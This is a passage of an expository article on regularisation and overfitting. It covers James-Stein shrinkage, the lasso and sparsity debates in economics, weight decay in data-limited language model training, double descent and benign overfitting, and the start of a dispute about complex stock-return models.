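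Regularisation can make a model with thousands of coefficients less flexible than one with ten. For the lasso, the effective number of parameters is the average number of non-zero coefficients. Searching for the best predictors adds flexibility, but shrinking the selected coefficients offsets this, so the count needs no correction for the search.

### The James-Stein result

Choosing the amount of shrinkage seems to require knowledge of the true values. In 1956 the statistician Charles Stein showed that this is not so when there are at least three values to estimate, and in 1961 he and Willard James published an explicit formula. Suppose x₁ to x_p are independent, normally distributed estimates of p different quantities, each unbiased with variance 1. The James-Stein estimator multiplies all of them by

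1 − (p − 2) / Σx_i²

If p is at least 3, the total expected squared error is lower than that of the unadjusted estimates, whatever the true values are. The table compares the total error for ten quantities that all have the same true value.

| True value of all ten | No shrinkage | Halving every estimate | James-Stein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 10 | 25.0 | 9.3 |

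Halving the estimates is more accurate than James-Stein for some true values, but it can greatly increase the error when the true values are far from zero. James-Stein avoids this because a large Σx_i² indicates that they are, and the formula then hardly shrinks the estimates.

The result surprised statisticians because the quantities can be unrelated. They could be the yield of a wheat field, the weight of a planet and the price of a house, in suitable units, and it seemed absurd that data on wheat could improve an estimate about a planet. Each unadjusted estimate is also the best unbiased one, and with only one or two quantities, any method with a lower error than the unadjusted estimates for some true values has a higher error for others.

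However, the guarantee covers only the total error. If nine of ten true values are 0 and the tenth is 4, the formula shrinks the estimates by about a third on average. This greatly improves the estimates of the nine, but the average estimate of the tenth falls to about 2.7. A forecaster who adds up many small effects can accept that, but an economist who wants to know one particular coefficient may not.

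### Early stopping, weight decay and averaging

Modellers can also regularise without an explicit penalty, for example by stopping training early. Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, changes the parameters in small steps, each in the direction that reduces training error fastest. In the example with two correlated predictors, suppose both coefficients start at zero and the step size is 0.005. The coefficient for the sum gets 95 per cent of the way to its least-squares value in one step. The coefficient for the difference covers only 5 per cent of the remaining distance at each step, so after 14 steps it is about halfway. Stopping there gives almost the same result as ridge with λ = 10. Modellers usually choose when to stop by watching the error on held-out data. Even without early stopping, gradient descent from zero tends to reach solutions with small coefficients,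 which matters in very large models.

Weight decay multiplies every weight in a network by a number slightly below 1 at each training step. With plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to a ridge penalty. In *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, Apte (2026) shows that constant decay leaves a single weight at a/(a + λ) times its best value, where a measures how sharply the error rises away from that value. This is the same multiplier that ridge gives. The equivalence fails for AdamW, a common training algorithm that rescales the step for each weight.

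Averaging many models is another form of regularisation. Random forests and Bayesian model averaging both reduce variance this way. Suppose the models that include a predictor have a combined probability of 0.3 and a coefficient of 0.5 for it, while the other models leave it out. Its averaged coefficient is then 0.15, so averaging shrinks the coefficient instead of forcing a choice between 0.5 and zero.

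### Prior knowledge or a tuned setting

A penalty can represent what the modeller believed before seeing the data. In Bayesian statistics, a prior distribution states how plausible each parameter value is beforehand, and the posterior distribution combines this with the evidence. Suppose the prior for each coefficient is normal, with mean 0 and variance τ², and the noise is normal with variance σ². Finding the most probable coefficients then means minimising

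RSS/σ² + Σβ_j²/τ²

which is ridge with λ = σ²/τ². An economist who expects effects of about 0.3, with a noise variance of 1, would set λ to 1/0.09, or about 11. For a single predictor with variance 1, this multiplies the estimate by 0.69 with 25 cases and by 0.99 with 1,000, so the prior matters less as data accumulate.

Under the same interpretation, the restrictions that theory-driven modellers impose are extreme priors. Constraining the effects of cost and tax to be equal is like giving zero prior probability to any difference between them. A penalty on the difference would still allow the estimated effects to differ if the data supported it.

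The lasso corresponds to a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and thicker tails than a normal distribution. This prior gives zero probability to a coefficient being exactly zero. The lasso still estimates some coefficients as exactly zero because its estimate is the single most probable set of coefficients. A Bayesian who uses this prior therefore has no reason to conclude from a zero estimate that the variable is irrelevant.

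Data-driven modellers usually tune λ by fitting the model at several values, say 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, and keeping the one with the lowest cross-validated error. This requires no belief about the coefficients, but it justifies the penalty only for new cases that resemble the held-out ones. It also selects λ for accurate predictions, and the coefficients remain biased estimates of effects.

Breiman disliked Bayesian methods and thought they had few practical successes. Andrew Gelman disputed this in *Reflections on Breiman's Two Cultures of Statistical Modeling* (2021), arguing that Bayesian inference is a form of regularised prediction and does not require the fitted model to be true. Gelman considered hierarchical Bayesian models and Breiman's random forests fundamentally similar, since both fit complicated functions and use regularisation to control overfitting.

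One of Gelman's examples concerns the accuracy of coronavirus tests. A prominent analysis had pooled several calibration studies as if they were one. Gelman and a colleague instead used a hierarchical model, which shrinks each study's result towards the overall average. Such a model can estimate the amount of shrinkage from how much the studies differ, as the James-Stein estimator does, so the penalty is partly a belief and partly learned from data. Gelman also recommended checking such models by cross-validation. The two readings are therefore compatible in practice, although only knowledge of the subject can justify a penalty when there are no suitable held-out cases.

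### Do only a few variables matter?

The lasso works best if the truth is sparse, meaning that only a few of the candidate variables matter. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, tested whether economic relationships are sparse in this sense. Under their prior, each coefficient was zero with probability 1 − q and otherwise came from a normal distribution. They estimated q and the variance of that distribution, so the estimates could indicate a few large effects, many small ones or anything in between.

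| Outcome | Candidate predictors | Cases | Share of predictors in the best-supported models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of US industrial production | 130 | 659 | About 23% |
| Economic growth across countries | 60 | 90 | All |
| Return on US shares above Treasury bills | 16 | 68 | All, by a small margin |
| Returns of individual US shares | 144 | About 1.4 million | Intermediate |
| Murder rates in US states | 284 | 576 | Very few |
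| US court rulings on seizures of property | 138 | 312 | Nearly all |

Only the murder data looked clearly sparse. For industrial production, the best-supported models had about 30 predictors, but Giannone and colleagues could not determine which 30. In tests on held-out data, an average over all the models usually predicted better than any single sparse model, including those chosen by variants of the lasso. Giannone and colleagues concluded that the sparsity economists assume may be an illusion. In their simulations, the lasso selected far too few variables when all 100 candidates had an effect, because it set many small coefficients to zero.

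In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, a reply to an earlier version of the paper, Fava and Lopes (2020) argued that the finding depends on the prior. They reran the analysis on five of the data sets after adding two predictors made of random numbers. The model rarely included these in the murder data, but in the data on the overall return on US shares it included one 71 per cent of the time and the other 48 per cent. Fava and Lopes then replaced the normal distribution with one that has thicker tails, which makes large effects more plausible. For industrial production, only 7 of the 130 predictors then appeared in more than half of the models. For the court rulings, the number fell from 106 to 30.

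A coefficient of exactly zero and one very close to zero give almost the same predictions, so the data can hardly distinguish them and the choice between them depends on the prior. This makes counts of relevant variables unreliable, but the finding that averaging predicts well is less affected. Fava and Lopes agree that economists should not assume sparsity without evidence.

Forecasting studies also suggest that the effect of regularisation depends on the prior and the problem. *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs* (2022) finds that the prior strongly affects how sparse a fitted model looks. According to *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025), economic series tend to move together, which favours methods that keep all of them. Ridge suits such data because it shrinks these common movements least. By contrast, *Inducing Sparsity and Shrinkage in Time-Varying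 Parameter Models* (2019) reports that setting small coefficients to zero after shrinking them improved forecasts, though much less in models with 3 series than in those with 8 or 20.

Sparsity also depends on how the analyst codes the variables. Suppose an outcome is one unit higher in the West than in three other regions. Only one of the three regional coefficients differs from zero if the North is the baseline, but all three are −1 if the West is. Least squares gives the same predictions with either baseline, while the lasso gives different ones.

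Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2023), in *The Fragility of Sparsity*, measured the consequences in three published studies that used lasso-type methods to choose control variables. Harmless changes in coding moved some estimated effects by two standard errors or more. In a study of abortion and crime, the estimated effect on violent crime ranged from −0.109 to −0.216, depending only on which redundant columns the researchers dropped. Tests tended to reject sparsity in all three studies, one of which used essentially the same crime data that Giannone and colleagues had found sparse. The questions differ, however, because omitting a control variable may bias an estimated effect even if the variable adds little to a prediction. Kolesár and colleagues recommend ordinary least squares unless the number of controls is close to or exceeds the number of cases.

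### Training language models on limited text

Regularisation has recently become more important for language models, which are neural networks that predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. When text is plentiful, a model trains on most of the data only once and has little opportunity to memorise it. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer" in deep networks and helps only by changing how training proceeds. Apte likewise writes that, when data are abundant, weight decay's main benefits are more stable training and lower final loss.

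But text is becoming scarce relative to computing power. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by 3 per cent a year while the computing power spent on training grows fourfold. They limited training data to 200 million tokens and studied how low the loss on held-out text could go with unlimited computing power. The loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

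With the usual weight decay of 0.1, repeating the text more often or enlarging the model eventually increased the loss. Kim and colleagues then jointly tuned weight decay, the learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) and the number of passes over the text. The last column of the table shows weight decay multiplied by the peak learning rate, which is how much the weights shrink in one step at that rate.

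| Parameters | Best weight decay | Multiple of the usual 0.1 | Best learning rate | Shrinkage per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 8 | 0.003 | 0.24% |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 | 0.003 | 0.48% |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 32 | 0.001 | 0.32% |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 32 | 0.001 | 0.32% |

The paper's main result, that the best weight decay is 30 times the usual value, therefore holds only for the two larger models, and part of that increase only compensates for a lower learning rate. Even so, with these settings the loss fell steadily as models grew, in line with theory that a well-tuned penalty removes the error peak seen in double descent. Kim and colleagues estimate that the loss would level off at 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best model without the stronger regularisation.

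Averaging separately trained models worked even better. An average of three models of 300 million parameters had a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The best members for a large average were trained with about half the weight decay and twice as many passes over the text as the best single model. This fits the earlier formula for the variance of an average. Averaging removes much of the variance, so each member can overfit more without making the average worse. An average of five models with 1.4 billion parameters matched what the standard method would achieve with 3.75 times as much text.

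Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, obtained a similar gain with 100 million tokens. Retuning with strong weight decay cut the loss of an ordinary language model with 257 million parameters from 3.88 to 3.42. Diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly masked tokens, had looked better mainly because researchers had regularised ordinary models too little, much as Efron had warned. The diffusion model's loss was lower than the ordinary model's with weak weight decay (3.60 against 3.88) but slightly higher with strong weight decay (3.48 against 3.42). Adding random masking to ordinary training still helped a little, and Xu and colleagues estimate that it was worth about 1.3 times as much text.

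Strong weight decay has a cost when text is not scarce. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models and estimated how much repetition adds to the loss. In their simplest formula, the addition is

P × number of repeats × parameters / unique tokens

and raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P from 0.023 to 0.007. For a model with 250 million parameters that repeats 100 million tokens seven times, the added loss falls from about 0.40 to 0.12. In single-pass training, however, the stronger setting raised the lowest loss that the formula allows from 1.84 to 2.05. The best weight decay was therefore higher when text was scarcer or computing power more plentiful.

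Weight decay directly reduced overfitting in these experiments, which is evidence against the claim that it never acts as a regulariser. The experiments do not settle what value to use. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) finds that values between 0.5 and 1.0 gave the lowest loss with 20 tokens per parameter, and that the best value fell with longer training. Lovelace and colleagues found 0.1 better than 1.0 at every budget in single-pass training, but they kept the learning rate the same across weight-decay settings, which may explain part of the disagreement.

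The gains also depend on the kind of training. When Kim and colleagues continued training an existing model with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, weight decay did not help, but averaging eight such models raised accuracy on mathematics tests from 35.8 to 40.6 per cent.

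## Whether error falls again when models grow very large

Many large neural networks interpolate their training data, meaning they fit every training case exactly, noise included, and still predict new cases well. If the U-shaped curve held in every case, models this flexible would predict badly unless a penalty constrained them. Researchers disagree about whether the classical picture of bias and variance is incomplete or still holds under a proper measure of complexity.

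### Networks that memorise random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) ran the experiment that made the problem famous. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, with 50,000 for training. They trained several networks on the true labels, then trained the same networks on random labels. The table shows accuracy without explicit regularisation. All three networks reached 100 per cent training accuracy on the true labels.

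| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three fully connected layers | 1.74 million | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |

The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly, taking only slightly longer than they did to learn the true ones. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, a network reached 95.2 per cent training accuracy on about a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

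Capacity bounds cannot explain the good results on true labels, because they give no useful guarantee for a class of models that can fit almost any labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that it does not help to apply the bounds only to the models that training can reach, on the assumption that these form a small, simple class. The same training procedure fitted 50,000 random labels, which a small class could not have done.

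Explicit regularisation doesn't explain the results either. Weight decay and random cropping of the photographs raised the Inception network's test accuracy from 85.8 to 89.1 per cent, which is useful but small compared with how far both figures are above chance. The number of parameters explains even less, since the network with the most parameters had the lowest accuracy.

### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, proposed that the U-shaped error curve is only the first part of a longer curve, which they called double descent. Test error falls, rises to a peak and then falls again. The peak comes at the interpolation threshold, where the model has just enough parameters to fit the training data exactly.

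Their clearest example uses random Fourier features. Each feature is a wave-shaped function of an image's pixels that the researchers draw at random and leave fixed, so fitting determines only the weight on each feature. With 10,000 images of handwritten digits, the error peaked at 10,000 features, where the model could not classify digits at all. With more features, the error fell below the lowest error reached before the peak. For a network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits, the error peaked near 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units. This peak came at ten times the number of images because the network had to fit ten outputs for each image.

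Belkin and colleagues suggested that a larger class of functions contains smoother ones that pass through the same points. When they fitted ten points, a scaled measure of coefficient size fell from 695 with 40 random features to 159 with 4,000. They also noted that some large networks are still below the interpolation threshold. Interpolating ImageNet might take about a billion parameters, more than many networks for that task had at the time.

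Nakkiran and colleagues reported the same pattern in modern networks in 2019. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) reviews their experiments, which include networks of a standard design trained for up to 4,000 passes over CIFAR-10 with 15 per cent of the labels deliberately wrong. The researchers measured the complexity of a training procedure by the largest number of cases it can fit with almost no error. Error on new cases is most likely to peak when this number is close to the number of training cases.

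Longer training lets a network fit more cases, so the error can also peak and then fall as training continues. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-Wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained three networks on CIFAR-10 with 30 per cent of the labels wrong. In the largest, the test loss fell for about 100 passes through the training data, rose until about 7,000 and then fell again. The two smaller networks fitted the wrong labels about as well by the end, but their test loss never fell a second time. An exact fit to noisy data is therefore not enough to produce the second descent.

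Researchers also observed double descent before it had a name. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces it to a 1989 experiment by Vallet and colleagues on artificial data. Opper and colleagues proved a version for a simple model in 1990, and Duin found similar curves on real data in 2000. Loog and colleagues add that some methods, such as linear support vector machines, showed no peak in these early studies.

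### What happens in linear regression

The mechanism also operates in linear regression. When there are more predictors than cases (p > n), many sets of coefficients usually fit the data exactly. Suppose the only training case has predictor values 1 and 2 and an outcome of 5. The coefficients (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit it, and their sums of squares are 25, 10 and 5. Gradient descent from zero reaches (1, 2) because each step changes the coefficients in proportion to the predictor values, which keeps them in the ratio 1 to 2. This solution has the smallest sum of squares of all the exact solutions.

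With more cases, gradient descent from zero also reaches the minimum-norm solution, as statisticians call it. Extra predictors reduce the sum of squared coefficients in this solution. If the training case also has a third predictor with the value 2, the minimum-norm coefficients become about (0.56, 1.11, 1.11), and their sum of squares falls from 5 to 2.8.

At p = n there is usually just one exact solution, and noise can change it greatly. Suppose two cases have predictor values (1, 1) and (1, 1.1). An error of 0.1 in the second outcome moves the coefficients by −1 and +1, because only the small difference in the second predictor can account for it. If a third predictor is added, with values 1 in the first case and −1 in the second, the same error moves no coefficient of the minimum-norm solution by more than 0.05.

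Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, worked out the resulting error for large samples. Suppose the predictors are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Let γ = p/n, let σ² be the noise variance, and let r² be the signal strength, the sum of the squared true coefficients. The expected error in excess of the noise is

σ²γ / (1 − γ) when γ < 1

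r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ² / (γ − 1) when γ > 1

Below the threshold the model has variance but no bias. The variance is close to the earlier figure of 1/n per predictor when there are few predictors, but it grows without limit as p approaches n. Above the threshold the model also has bias, because n cases provide information about only n of the p directions in which the coefficients could lie. The minimum-norm solution sets the components in the other directions to zero, which on average loses a share 1 − n/p of the signal. The variance falls as p increases, because the model spreads the noise over more and smaller coefficients.

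The table uses a noise variance of 1 and a signal strength of 5. The last column shows the error with the best ridge penalty, which in this case is λ = pσ²/r².

| p/n | Squared bias | Variance | Excess error | Excess error with tuned ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 1.59 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10.00 | 10.45 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 3.50 | 3.11 |
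| 10 | 4.50 | 0.11 | 4.61 | 4.59 |

In this example, error falls again past the threshold, but never to the level of the small model. Past the threshold, excess error reaches its minimum of 3.47 when p is about 1.8 times n, then rises towards 5, the excess error from ignoring the predictors altogether. A model with half as many predictors as cases has an excess error of only 1.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages large models, though, because the signal strength stays at 5 in every row while the number of predictors sharing it grows. A larger model therefore has more coefficients to estimate without any additional signal.

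The formulas also imply that more data can make predictions worse. With 100 predictors, the excess error is 3.5 for 50 cases, about 9 for 111 and 1 for 200.

### Removing the peak

In the last column of the table, the error has no peak and keeps rising with the number of predictors. Hastie and colleagues proved that the best ridge penalty beats the minimum-norm solution at every ratio of p to n when the predictors are uncorrelated. In large samples, leave-one-out cross-validation finds a penalty that performs as well as the best one, so the analyst doesn't need to know the signal strength.

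The same remedy works in engineering. Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026), in *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, reconstructed world maps of sea temperature from a limited number of sensors, describing each map as a mixture of 100 typical patterns. Without regularisation, the error usually spiked when the number of sensors was close to 100, which made the common practice of using as many sensors as patterns the worst choice. A ridge-type penalty removed the spike.

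Averaging predictions also helps, as the earlier formula for the variance of an average suggests. In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) trained image networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent label noise. The test loss of single networks had a clear peak, but no clear peak remained after averaging the predicted probabilities from eight runs of an approximate Bayesian method.

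They then made all the labels random. The best prediction is then to give each of the ten classes a probability of 10 per cent, which gives a loss of 2.303. Near the threshold, single networks had an average loss of 8.659, while the Bayesian average had a loss of 2.303. Much of the peak therefore seems to come from relying on one overconfident fit.

These remedies may explain why users of large models rarely see a peak in error. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, and suggests that early stopping and similar practices are one reason. Kim and colleagues' results with strong weight decay fit this explanation.

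### When a larger model predicts better

A large model can predict better than a small one if its extra predictors contain information that the small model lacks. Hastie and colleagues show that the lowest error can then lie above the threshold, provided that the signal is stronger than the noise and the small model omits enough of the signal. They also study predictors that are all noisy measurements of a few hidden factors. Each new predictor adds a little information about the factors, and for natural choices of the settings the error keeps falling as predictors are added beyond the threshold. With very many predictors, the best ridge penalty in that model shrinks to zero, so plain interpolation does as well as ridge regression with any penalty.

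*Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (Xu, Shen and Zhao, 2026) gives exact formulas for a case in which omitting any term reduces accuracy. The task is to recover a set of coefficients of equal expected size from noisy observations. With observations at 80 per cent of the possible points and no noise, the full model has an error of 0.2 and the best model below the threshold has an error of 0.8, where fitting no terms gives an error of 1. By the paper's formulas, the full model has the lowest error whenever the noise has less total energy than the signal, and fitting no terms is best when the noise has more.

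Interpolation is harmless, or benign, when fitting the noise exactly adds almost nothing to the error on new cases. Bartlett, Long and colleagues gave the conditions for this in linear regression in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2020). The inputs must vary strongly in a few directions, and these must carry the signal. The remaining variation must be spread thinly over far more directions than there are cases, and its total must be small enough not to distort the estimates of the strong effects.

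Suppose there are 1,000 cases and the noise variance is 1. Ten strong predictors, each with variance 1, carry a signal of strength 5. Another 100,000 weak predictors, each with variance 0.0001, have no effect on the outcome. The minimum-norm solution fits all 1,000 outcomes exactly, yet its excess error is only about 0.02.

This works because each case has its own pattern of weak predictors, which the model uses to fit the noise. A new case has a different pattern, so the fitted noise hardly affects its prediction. The weak predictors act on the ten strong coefficients like a ridge penalty of about 10, shrinking them by 1 per cent. If the same weak variation were spread over only 2,000 predictors, the patterns would overlap much more and the excess error would be about 1.

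Least squares on the ten strong predictors alone would have an excess error of about 0.01, so knowing which predictors matter still helps even when interpolation is harmless. The conditions for harmless interpolation are also assumptions about the subject, since they require the signal to lie where the inputs vary most. Whether anything similar holds for stock returns is a separate dispute.

*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) distinguishes benign overfitting from two worse kinds. Tempered overfitting clearly increases the error but leaves the predictions roughly right, and catastrophic overfitting makes them wrong almost everywhere, as at the peak of double descent. The nearest-neighbour rule from the first section is an example of tempered overfitting, with nearly twice the lowest possible error.

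### Counting parameters differently

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar argue in *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) that the second descent comes from what researchers put on the horizontal axis. For example, Belkin and colleagues made their random forests more complex up to the threshold by allowing more leaves per tree, but past it they added more trees instead. Averaging more trees reduces variance, so treating this as a continuation of the same increase in complexity is misleading.

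For methods other than neural networks, Curth and colleagues replace the parameter count with an effective number of parameters for new inputs. For linear regression, this is n times the variance of the predictions, divided by the noise variance. With 100 cases, the models in the table with p/n of 1.1, 2 and 10 have effective numbers of 1,000, 100 and 11. By this measure, the model with the most predictors is the simplest. From simplest to most complex, the models have excess errors of 4.61, 3.50 and 10.45, so the error follows a U shape.

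The calculation explains why a model with 1,000 coefficients can behave like a small one. But it also plots error against variance, which is part of the error, so the error has to rise at the right-hand end. Recovering a U-shaped curve this way is therefore weaker support for the classical picture than it first appears.

Later studies give mixed results. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) extends the argument to neural networks and finds that bigger networks do not necessarily learn more complex functions for new cases. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) uses a different measure and still finds double descent in random Fourier features and random forests. It also suggests that the second descent in Belkin and colleagues' digit network may be an artefact, because that descent begins exactly where they changed how they set the initial weights. However,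 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the same kind of initial weights at every size also showed double descent.

In a 2024 note, *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, Curth traces the confusion to an older convention. Classical statisticians often held the inputs fixed and measured how well a model would predict new outcomes at those same inputs, as Efron did in his work on optimism. Every interpolating model predicts the old outcomes at those inputs. Its expected squared error is therefore 2σ², twice the lowest possible, because the old and new outcomes both contain noise. Under this convention, interpolation is never harmless and a second descent is impossible.

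Interpolating models make different predictions at new inputs. In the example with 100,000 weak predictors, the total error is 2 at the old inputs and about 1.02 at new ones. The intuition that an exact fit must be harmful was therefore correct for error at the old inputs, which classical statisticians often studied, but machine learning researchers usually study error at new inputs.

### Whether older theory already explains it

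Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that double descent is neither new nor special to neural networks, and that long-established theory can explain it. On this view, a learner should use a very flexible class of models and prefer the simpler ones that fit the data.

One such theory extends the earlier calculation for M models. Instead of giving every model an equal share of the permitted chance of error, it gives a larger share to models with a short description in some code that the analyst fixes in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error of a model with a description of b bits then exceeds its training error by at most

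√([b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)] / 2n)

With 50,000 training cases and δ = 0.05, a network that compresses to 5,000 bits has a margin of 19 percentage points, however many parameters it has. A larger network can therefore have a smaller margin than a small one if it compresses to fewer bits, and Wilson reports that larger models in the second descent can be more compressible.

The random-label experiment is consistent with this bound. Writing down 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, so a network that fits them all will almost never have a much shorter description. The margin is then more than 100 percentage points, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee about error on new data.

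Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that such bounds are valid but deny that they explain why large networks predict well. In the classical theory, a simple class of models comes with a guarantee that holds for every possible data-generating process. The newer accounts rely instead on the simplicity of individual models, meaning their smoothness, small coefficients or short descriptions. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links any of these properties to good prediction as generally. The length of a description also depends on the code, so the same model can be short in one code and long in another. A compression bound is therefore useful only if the models that fit the data happen to be short in the chosen code, which is an assumption about the data.

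Noisy labels are a further problem for the older theory. If 10 per cent of labels are wrong at random, an interpolating model has a training error of zero and a true error of at least 10 per cent. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, no bound on the gap between these errors can then be smaller than 10 percentage points, however large the sample.

Wilson and Sterkenburg are partly answering different questions. A bound can certify a compressible network after training, but it cannot explain why compressible networks can classify photographs well. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several possible explanations: the world itself may be simple, people may collect and organise data in ways that create simple patterns, or particular kinds of data may have a structure that suits particular networks. They cite some empirical support for the last explanation from Teney and colleagues, who find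 that neural networks' usual bias towards simple functions is nearly ideal for classifying images but not for data in tables.

### Harmful overfitting in diffusion models

Research on image generators shows that a preference for small or smooth solutions can also do harm. A diffusion model learns to remove artificial noise from training images, then generates new images by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Large diffusion models can reproduce their training images, even though each training task is a regression, where one might expect overfitting to be harmless.

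In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 29,000 to 240 million parameters on small greyscale photographs of faces. They gave each photograph a fixed number of noisy copies. With 2,048 photographs and eight copies of each, there were about 17 million values to fit, and the test loss peaked at roughly that many parameters. In larger networks the loss fell again but stayed above its earlier minimum.

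The cause is the training task. When the training set contains many noisy copies of each photograph, the function that best removes their noise is one that returns the training photographs. Gradient descent still tends to find well-behaved solutions, but these are good approximations to the wrong function. As the models grew past the peak, variance fell, as it does in ordinary regression, while bias stayed high. In a simplified model that Urfin and colleagues solved exactly, overfitting was harmless with one noisy copy per image but already harmful with two.

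Normal training pairs each image with thousands of different noise patterns, so error peaks only in models far larger than ordinary ones. Users therefore see only the rising part of the curve. Urfin and colleagues also cite a 2026 proof by Farghly and colleagues that diffusion models cannot both overfit and generalise well unless the number of training images grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

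Large diffusion models are still worth using if they are regularised. When Urfin and colleagues stopped training early, at the best moment, test loss fell steadily with size, and large models beat every fully trained small one. They tested only one set of photographs and relatively small networks, so the pattern may not hold for commercial image generators.

### What would settle the dispute

All sides accept that the error of unregularised least squares peaks at p = n and then falls, but they disagree about whether size itself improves predictions in practice. To test this, researchers could tune the penalty separately at each size, set the initial weights in the same way throughout, and compare the best small model with the best large one on the same new cases. In this comparison, the small model predicts better in Hastie and colleagues' uncorrelated example, and the large one predicts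 better in the diffusion experiments. Repeating the comparison on images, tables and time series would show which features of the data determine which model predicts better.

The argument about complexity requires a measure of complexity that does not already include the error it is meant to predict. Researchers would have to calculate it from the training data alone, and it would have to rank networks of different designs correctly on both noisy and clean labels. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) proposes one candidate, effective dimensionality, which closely tracked test performance among models with almost no training error. A measure that also predicted the failure of large diffusion models would be much stronger evidence for the classical view.

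To answer Sterkenburg and colleagues, theorists would need to prove that the simpler of two interpolating models predicts better under conditions that researchers can check for a given kind of data. Bartlett and colleagues come close for linear regression by specifying what the inputs must be like. Neural networks are harder to analyse because they construct their own features during training, so theorists do not know beforehand which directions matter.

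## The dispute over complex models of stock returns

The stock market is a hard test for very large models. The standard monthly record of American share returns starts in 1926, so it has little more than 1,000 months. The signal is also weak. Coqueret and Laguerre (2026), in *Overparametrized models with posterior drift*, note that economic variables usually explain less than 5 per cent of the variation in monthly returns. Their relation to returns may also change over time. In such conditions, many economists followed the advice in Box and Jenkins's time series textbook to use "the smallest possible number of parameters for adequate representations".

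Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) argued for the opposite in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*. In slides on the work, Kelly and colleagues say that an analyst should use "the largest P you can compute", where P is the number of features. They reason that a small model is preferable only if it is correctly specified, and that no model ever is. The first claim is too strong, since a false model with fewer predictors can predict better than a true one when data are scarce, as in the example of the weak predictor.

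### Turning 15 predictors into 12,000 features

Kelly and colleagues forecast the monthly return on the US stock market from 15 variables, including the dividend-price ratio, interest rates, inflation and the previous month's return. They converted these into random Fourier features, the wave-shaped functions that Belkin and colleagues used on images of digits. To make a pair of features, a computer draws a random weight for each variable from a normal distribution, calculates the weighted sum ω′x, and takes

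sin(γω′x) and cos(γω′x)

where γ, usually 2, controls how quickly the waves rise and fall. Suppose there are two variables with values 0.5 and −1, and the computer draws weights of 0.3 and 0.8. The weighted sum is −0.65, so the features are sin(−1.3) = −0.96 and cos(−1.3) = 0.27. Repeating this with 6,000 sets of weights gives 12,000 features. They contain no information beyond the original variables, but a weighted sum of them can approximate almost any smooth function of those variables.

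Each month, Kelly and colleagues fitted a ridge regression to data from only the previous 12 months, forecast the next month's return, and took a position in the market proportional to the forecast. They judged the strategy mainly by its Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that on Treasury bills divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. A strategy can have a good Sharpe ratio even when its forecasts have large squared errors. If the true expected returns in two months are 1 and −1 per cent, forecasts of 10 and −10 per cent have large squared errors, but an investor who follows them bets in the right direction both times.

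Their theorem applies when the number of features P and the number of months T are both large. It assumes that the total predictability of returns is fixed and spread evenly, on average, over all the features in the true model. A small model then misses most of the signal, and each added feature captures a little more of it. Once P exceeds T, the minimum-norm solution also shrinks as features are added, which makes the strategy less volatile. The Sharpe ratio therefore rises with complexity, except near P = T, where it collapses if the model has little or no penalty.

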